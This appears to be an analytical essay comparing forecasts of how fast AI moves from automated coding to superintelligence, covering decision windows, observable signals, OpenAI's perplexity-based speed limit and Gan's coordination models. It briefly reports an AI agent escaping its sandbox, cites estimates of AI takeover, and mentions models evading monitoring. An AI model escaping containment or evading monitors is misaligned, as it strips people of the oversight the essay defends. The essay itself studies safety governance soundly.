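|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *AI 2027*, April 2025 | SC | ASI | One story | Race ending | 9 months | Convert to any other events in the story |
| Kokotajlo and Lifland, April 2025 | SC | SAR | Median | SC in March 2027, no growth in training compute | 4 months | Compare with FutureSearch |
| FutureSearch, April 2025 | SC | SAR | Combined median of four forecasters | SC in March 2027 | 7 months | Compare with the row above |
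| Kokotajlo and Lifland, April 2025 | SC | ASI | Median | SC in March 2027, no growth in training compute | 13 months | Compare with the row below |
| AI Futures Project, December 2025 | SC | ASI | Share of simulations | Compute grows | 38% at least as fast as the row above | Compare with the row above, allowing for the new test for ASI |
| Lifland on AXRP, early 2026 | AC | TED-AI | Median gap | Compute grows, unclear whether slowdowns count | 1.25 years | Convert to a start at 2x coding uplift by adding about 21 months |
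| Lifland on AXRP, early 2026 | AC | ASI | Median gap | Same as the row above | 2 years | Compare with the row above, convert in the same way |
| Davidson, 2023 | AI could do 20% of the economy's cognitive tasks | 100% | Median | Counts ability, not use | 3 years | Compare with the row below |
| Davidson, 2023 | AI could do 20% of cognitive tasks in AI R&D | 100% | Median, interpolated | Counts ability, not use | About 5.5 years | Compare with the row above |
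| Cotra, October 2025 | R&D fully or almost fully automated | Superintelligence that nobody can control | Single guess | Nobody slows progress | 12 months | Neither |
| Metaculus, October 2026 | Weakly general AI | Superintelligent AI | Median of 357 forecasters | None stated | 28.1 months | Compare with earlier answers to the same question |
| Metaculus, October 2025 | Weakly general AI | Superintelligent oracle | Median of 240 forecasters | None stated | 22.4 months | Compare with 32.6 months for superintelligent AI at that time |
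| Christiano, November 2026 | Date of the lecture | AI takeover | Probability | Development as fast as possible | About 50% within 3 years | Neither, because the 3 years are a deadline and not a measured gap |

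## Which milestones suit which decision

Forecasters who agree on every date may still disagree about whose action counts, whether people can still act once AI does the research, and whether a milestone is useful if nobody can see it happen.

### Whose action counts

Someone who measures the window from AC to SAR is mostly thinking of people inside the leading company. Starting the window when the public notices reflects doubt that companies will stop unless somebody makes them.

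A model by the economist Li Gan (2026) gives these doubts some support. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* simulates a race between three equal companies. When one company is made to cut its AI research almost to nothing, the other two slow down somewhat, and the chance of catastrophe falls from 75% to 57%. When all three follow the same rule, it falls to 6%, so one company's restraint achieves about a quarter of the reduction that a common rule does.

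OpenAI's leaders also want common rules, so that cautious companies don't fall behind. *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) reports them as saying that OpenAI suspended the training and testing of its strongest models in September, "at a real competitive cost", because an AI agent had escaped from its sandbox. So a company can still stop by itself, at least briefly, but whether that does any good depends on its rivals. If they published how much computing power they had used for training that month, outsiders could see whether they had slowed down too.

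Everyone who might act also needs time to respond, so the last moment to start comes before the window closes:

latest useful start = closing date − time needed to respond

In the race ending of *AI 2027*, the point of no return comes in December 2027. Suppose company staff need a few days to stop a system, a government needs a month to issue and enforce an order, and the public needs four months to get a response. Four months is roughly the time between Coxon's post and the companies' deadline for hiring auditors.

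| Who acts | Earliest clear signal | Latest useful start | Time left to start |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company staff | SC, March 2027 | December 2027 | 9 months |
| Government | Briefing to the President, May 2027 | November 2027 | 6 months |
| Public | Leak to the press, October 2027 | August 2027 | −2 months |

The public learns the important facts two months too late. It would have had a month to spare if it had reacted to OpenBrain's announcement of AGI in July, so an early, vague signal can be more useful to voters than solid evidence that comes later. Company staff could start reacting before March, because they notice AI speeding up their own work.

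A government that halts its own companies has another deadline, the day a rival country catches up. The AI Futures Project puts the leading country's lead at four to eight months, but thinks its rival would need about a year to catch up if the leader stopped. Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, treats that year as the longest a government can delay.

The rival needs longer than the original lead because it makes much of its progress by copying, which slows down as there is less left to copy. But if both countries agree to pause, the margin shrinks over time because growing computing power makes cheating quicker. Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, calculates that a rival would need 12 months to catch up if it cheated from the first day, 8.6 months if it started a year into the pause, and 5.7 months if it started after two years. Inspectors who took ten months to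 discover the cheating would be in time at the start of the pause but too late a year into it.

### Once AI does the research

Whether the window should close at SAR or later depends on how useful control of chips and electricity is to people who can't follow the AI's work.

A company could test part of this by letting AI run whole research projects, planting faults in the results, and counting how many its staff find as AI does more of the work. If staff still found nearly all the faults when AI did 90% of the work, SAR would look too early as the end of the window. If they already missed most of the faults at 50%, ending the window at SAR would be too late.

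OpenAI and Anthropic have both tied their recent proposals to human supervision. OpenAI's leaders want the first limit on AI to depend on whether people can still monitor what models do. Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, writes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that "we must avoid recursive self-improvement without human oversight". On this view, the window closes when AI advances so far that people can no longer supervise it, so better monitoring could keep the window open longer even if AI kept improving at the same pace.

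Which pair of milestones to use depends on the decision someone has to make.

| Decision | Opens at | Closes at | Question the window answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| A safety team chooses projects for AI | 2x coding uplift | SAR | How long can AI speed up safety research while people still check it? |
| A company considers a pause | AC | SAR | How soon could AI train its successor without people? |
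| A legislature drafts a reporting law | Today | AC | How long is left to bring the law into force? |
| A government prepares emergency powers | First official warning | Point of no return | How quickly must an order take effect? |
| A rival country considers negotiating | Today | The leader's decisive strategic advantage | How long will it have any bargaining power? |
| A student chooses a degree | Today | Point of no return | Will the training be useful in time? |

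Using a figure from the wrong row can do harm. For example, Lifland's two years from AC to ASI would falsely reassure the legislature, which has to finish its law before those two years begin.

### Which signals people can see

The point of no return matters whether or not anyone sees it, so it is a good milestone for deciding how soon to start work. It would not work as a trigger for a law, because nobody could tell when the law applied. A legal trigger has to be visible when it happens, even if it only roughly matches what people care about.

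One candidate is an AI's time horizon, which is the length of the tasks it can complete with a given reliability, measured by how long they take a person. Another is a benchmark index, which combines scores from many tests into one number.

| Signal | Can outsiders see it? | Can a company distort it? | How closely does it track automated AI research? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coding uplift | Rarely, and mostly through staff surveys | Yes, through the questions or the choice of staff | Closely up to AC, poorly after that |
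| Share of research led by AI | Only if the company publishes it | Yes, through the definition of "lead" | Closely, all the way to SAR |
| Time horizon | Yes, for released models | Partly, by training on similar tasks | Loosely |
| Revenue | Yes, after a delay | Hard to fake, but prices affect it | Loosely |
| Benchmark index | Yes, for released models | Partly, by training for the tests | Fairly well for general ability, less well for research |

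The signals that best track the research are the hardest to observe. The AI Futures Project prefers coding uplift for forecasting AC because it is easier to guess how much uplift is needed than how long a time horizon is needed, and it isn't clear that any finite time horizon would be enough. *Anthropic is going all in on ability without intelligence*, a post about time horizons, adds that longer test tasks also tend to need more specialist knowledge. An AI may therefore reach a longer time horizon because it knows more about machine learning, rather than because it can stay on task for longer.

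Individual benchmarks stop being informative once models do well on them. Scores on the MMLU test, for example, rose from 43.9% in 2020 to 90.2% in 2025, according to the newsletter Understanding AI. About 6.5% of its questions contain errors, so an honest score can't go much above 93%. An index avoids this problem by adding harder tests, but it may still date a change differently from other measures. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* reports a 90% acceleration in April 2024 on Epoch's own index, and a 40% acceleration in October 2024 on METR's time horizon.

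Outsiders can't test models that a company hasn't released. On 4 December 2026, Anthropic published charts that included three unreleased models from August, September and November. The Chinese outlet 机器之心 noted in *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026) that the November model scored well above the company's best public one. Anyone relying on a public index would have missed the November model, and outsiders learned of the August model at least three months late.

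In the AI Futures Project's data, revenue has grown tenfold for every 15 points on the capability index. But revenue could become misleading if a company paused its research, because the company would have more computing power for customers and its revenue might rise while its AI did not improve. Kokotajlo found it reassuring that his estimates from uplift, time horizon and revenue all put AC at roughly the same date, though he had chosen the inputs for all three.

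In *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, Lorica (2026) plans to watch the share of model development that AI does, and whether people are getting better at monitoring it. For now, outsiders would mostly have to trust the companies' own figures. A commenter on Redwood Research's blog suggested that independent researchers write the survey for company staff. This would give companies less room to choose flattering questions.

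More studies like METR's eleven-week study at Anthropic could settle how much internal data outsiders need to see. If public indices moved within a month or two of the internal measures at several companies, the indices would be good enough for most purposes. If they lagged by six months, governments would need regular access to the companies' own data.

A regulator could also watch how companies use their chips instead of waiting for a milestone. Gan compares six rules by what someone would have to observe to enforce them. To enforce a full pause, inspectors need to know that no computing power is training or improving models. To enforce a rule that companies may only use AI that is several months old for their research, inspectors need to know which model the researchers use. A ceiling on monthly risk comes closest to what people care about, but someone has to estimate the risk.

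### A speed limit based on perplexity

On 22 November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed a different signal in *Perplexity and Intelligence*. He argues that companies should compare their models by perplexity and use it to help set shared safety standards. Eight days later, Sam Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed that AI companies agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability. The limits could loosen as safety methods improved, but a company would have to show it had enough safeguards before passing each one.

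Perplexity describes how well a model predicts text it hasn't seen. The model reads a passage one token at a time (a token is a word or part of one) and gives each possible next token a probability. Its loss is its average surprise at the tokens that actually come next:

loss = average of −ln(probability given to the actual next token)

perplexity = e^loss

A perplexity of 8 means that the model is as unsure, on average, as if it were choosing among eight equally likely tokens. Lower perplexity is better. Companies measure perplexity after pretraining, when a model has learned from huge amounts of text. Reinforcement learning, in which the model practises tasks and gets rewards for doing them well, comes afterwards.

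Kaplan replied on 4 December, welcoming the idea of shared measures and publishing Anthropic's own loss figures, but he objected that loss misses everything a model learns from reinforcement learning. *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网, reports his examples. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 have almost the same loss but score 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's internal index of ability. GPT-4.5 has a lower loss than o3 but scores 137 to o3's 149, so a limit on loss would have stopped GPT-4.5 before the more capable o3.

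He also thought companies could easily game such a limit by changing the training method so that the loss looks worse but the model is no weaker. A limit on pretraining alone would also encourage companies to do more reinforcement learning, which he considers more likely to produce misaligned behaviour. Anthropic has thousands of reinforcement learning environments, and has evidence that flawed ones contributed to some recent incidents. Lorica points to another of Anthropic's concerns, that companies could use the time below the limit to find better ways to train models.

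OpenAI's chart supports the first objection. According to Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026), perplexity hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later. A perplexity limit set just beyond GPT-4 would have allowed nearly all the progress in between. Perplexity has improved a great deal since GPT-5.3, so it may be a better guide now. But OpenAI admits that it tested the models on only a small amount of text, and the philosopher Toby Ord suspects that the shape of the curve comes from the way OpenAI measured perplexity.

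Comparing companies is harder still. Suppose two equally good models read the same passage and their surprise adds up to 500. If one divides the passage into 250 tokens and the other into 200, they get different results:

e^(500/250) ≈ 7.4

e^(500/200) ≈ 12.2

The second model looks worse only because its tokens are longer. Companies could correct for that by measuring loss per character, but they would also have to use the same test text. *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) reports Kaplan's warning that only the shapes of the two companies' curves are comparable, because each company uses its own data and units.

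Supporters of the proposal can accept much of this. Pachocki suggested basing limits on loss "and other measurements", as Kaplan acknowledges. Kaplan would add a model's ability after all its training, its ability to evade monitoring and how much it speeds up AI research. Cotra called perplexity a natural metric for setting limits. A METR employee, speaking personally, thought it much better than computing power alone, because much of the recent acceleration seems to come from using that power more efficiently.

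Perplexity is probably most useful to a company's own staff. They can measure it before reinforcement learning begins and use it to forecast how strong the pretrained model will be, which gives them an earlier warning than any test of the finished product. It is much weaker as an end milestone. The AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky pointed out that nobody had predicted which abilities would appear at which perplexity, so a limit set at a given perplexity might come long before SAR or long after it.

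Companies could test the proposal by publishing perplexity, final ability and research speedup for the same models. If perplexity had improved before every large jump in the other two, a limit on perplexity would have given useful warning. o3 gained 22 points over GPT-4o with almost no change in loss, which is already evidence against the proposal.

The proposal also has gaps that no metric can fill. Constantin notes that Altman and Brockman didn't say where the first limit should be, who would check that companies kept to it, or what would happen if a company exceeded it.

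### Gan's models of pacing

Gan's papers all use a window that runs from AC to TED-AI and lasts 18 months at full speed. The 18-month length and a 75% chance of catastrophe during the window come from a worked example by the AI Futures Project. Gan uses both figures to illustrate a scenario, not as estimates.

At full speed, a company uses half of its computing power to make AI more capable, 5% for safety research and the rest for customers. Its total computing power doubles every six months. Better AI also speeds up the research, so the same computing power produces progress ten times as fast at TED-AI as at AC. The company needs about 15 months to get halfway to TED-AI but only three more to finish. Gan assumes that three quarters of the danger falls in those last three months. A government that needed four months to respond would therefore be too late if it waited for the halfway point.

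Some of the danger comes from using a capable AI and grows with every month of use, while the rest comes from training stronger AI and grows with every gain in capability. Safety research reduces both, and a year of it at the usual 5% cuts the danger at every later level by almost two thirds. Slowing down gives people more time for this research but also exposes them for longer to the AI they already have.

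In the model of racing companies, three of them compete for a commercial prize, and a catastrophe at any one of them destroys what all three have at stake. Each company keeps the whole benefit of its own speed but bears only a third of the danger it adds. To compare a company's interests with the group's, Gan adds up the danger over the whole window as a cumulative hazard:

chance of catastrophe = 1 − e^(−cumulative hazard)

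A racing company accepts a month's delay only if the delay lowers this hazard by at least 0.083. The three companies together would accept it for a reduction of 0.0025, so they would go much more slowly if they could agree on a common rule. Gan then repeats the calculation with a window of 36 months.

| | 18 months at full speed | 36 months at full speed |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of catastrophe when companies race | 75% | 75% |
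| Length of the window with coordination | 69 months | 84 months |
| Chance of catastrophe with coordination | 6% | 4% |
| Length with coordination and at most 12 months' delay | 30 months | 48 months |
| Chance of catastrophe with at most 12 months' delay | 47% | 43% |

Doubling the window seems to make little difference because Gan calibrates both versions to give a 75% chance of catastrophe at full speed and a 40% chance with a 12-month pause at the start. People have twice as long for safety research in the slower version, but the calibration cancels out the benefit by making each level of AI more dangerous.

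Gan's equations allow a rough estimate of how much this matters. Suppose every level of capability arrived twice as late but was no more dangerous than in the 18-month version, and safety research was just as productive. The cumulative hazard at full speed would fall from 1.39 to about 0.57:

chance of catastrophe = 1 − e^(−0.57) ≈ 43%

The longer window would then lower the risk from 75% to 43% even if nobody slowed down. (The matching 43% in the table is a coincidence.) So we can't tell from Gan's comparison whether a longer window is safer. The comparison suggests that if a slow takeoff and a fast one were equally dangerous, coordination would help about as much in both. The limit on delay matters far more than the length of the window, since removing the limit from the 18-month version lowers the risk from 47% to 6%.

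The results also depend on where the window closes. Gan assumes that the danger ends at TED-AI, for example because people could use a TED-AI they still controlled to help align its successors. Someone who closed the window at ASI would have to add the danger from the steps between TED-AI and ASI. The results depend on the 75% starting chance of catastrophe too. When Gan starts from 25% instead, coordination lowers the chance to about 4%, a reduction of 21 percentage points rather than 69.

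The most useful number that nobody has measured is the productivity of safety research. Gan calculates what it would take to keep the risk near 1% a month while reaching TED-AI no more than 12 months late. Without any protection, the final AI would be about 57 times as dangerous as the limit allows. At the productivity Gan assumes, putting all computing power into safety research would halve the danger every 2.9 months, so reaching the limit would take about 17 of the company's 30 months. If safety research were less than 57% as productive as Gan assumes, no plan could meet both goals. Researchers could start measuring that productivity by planting dangerous flaws in AI systems and recording how many a safety team can find and fix before and after several more months of work.
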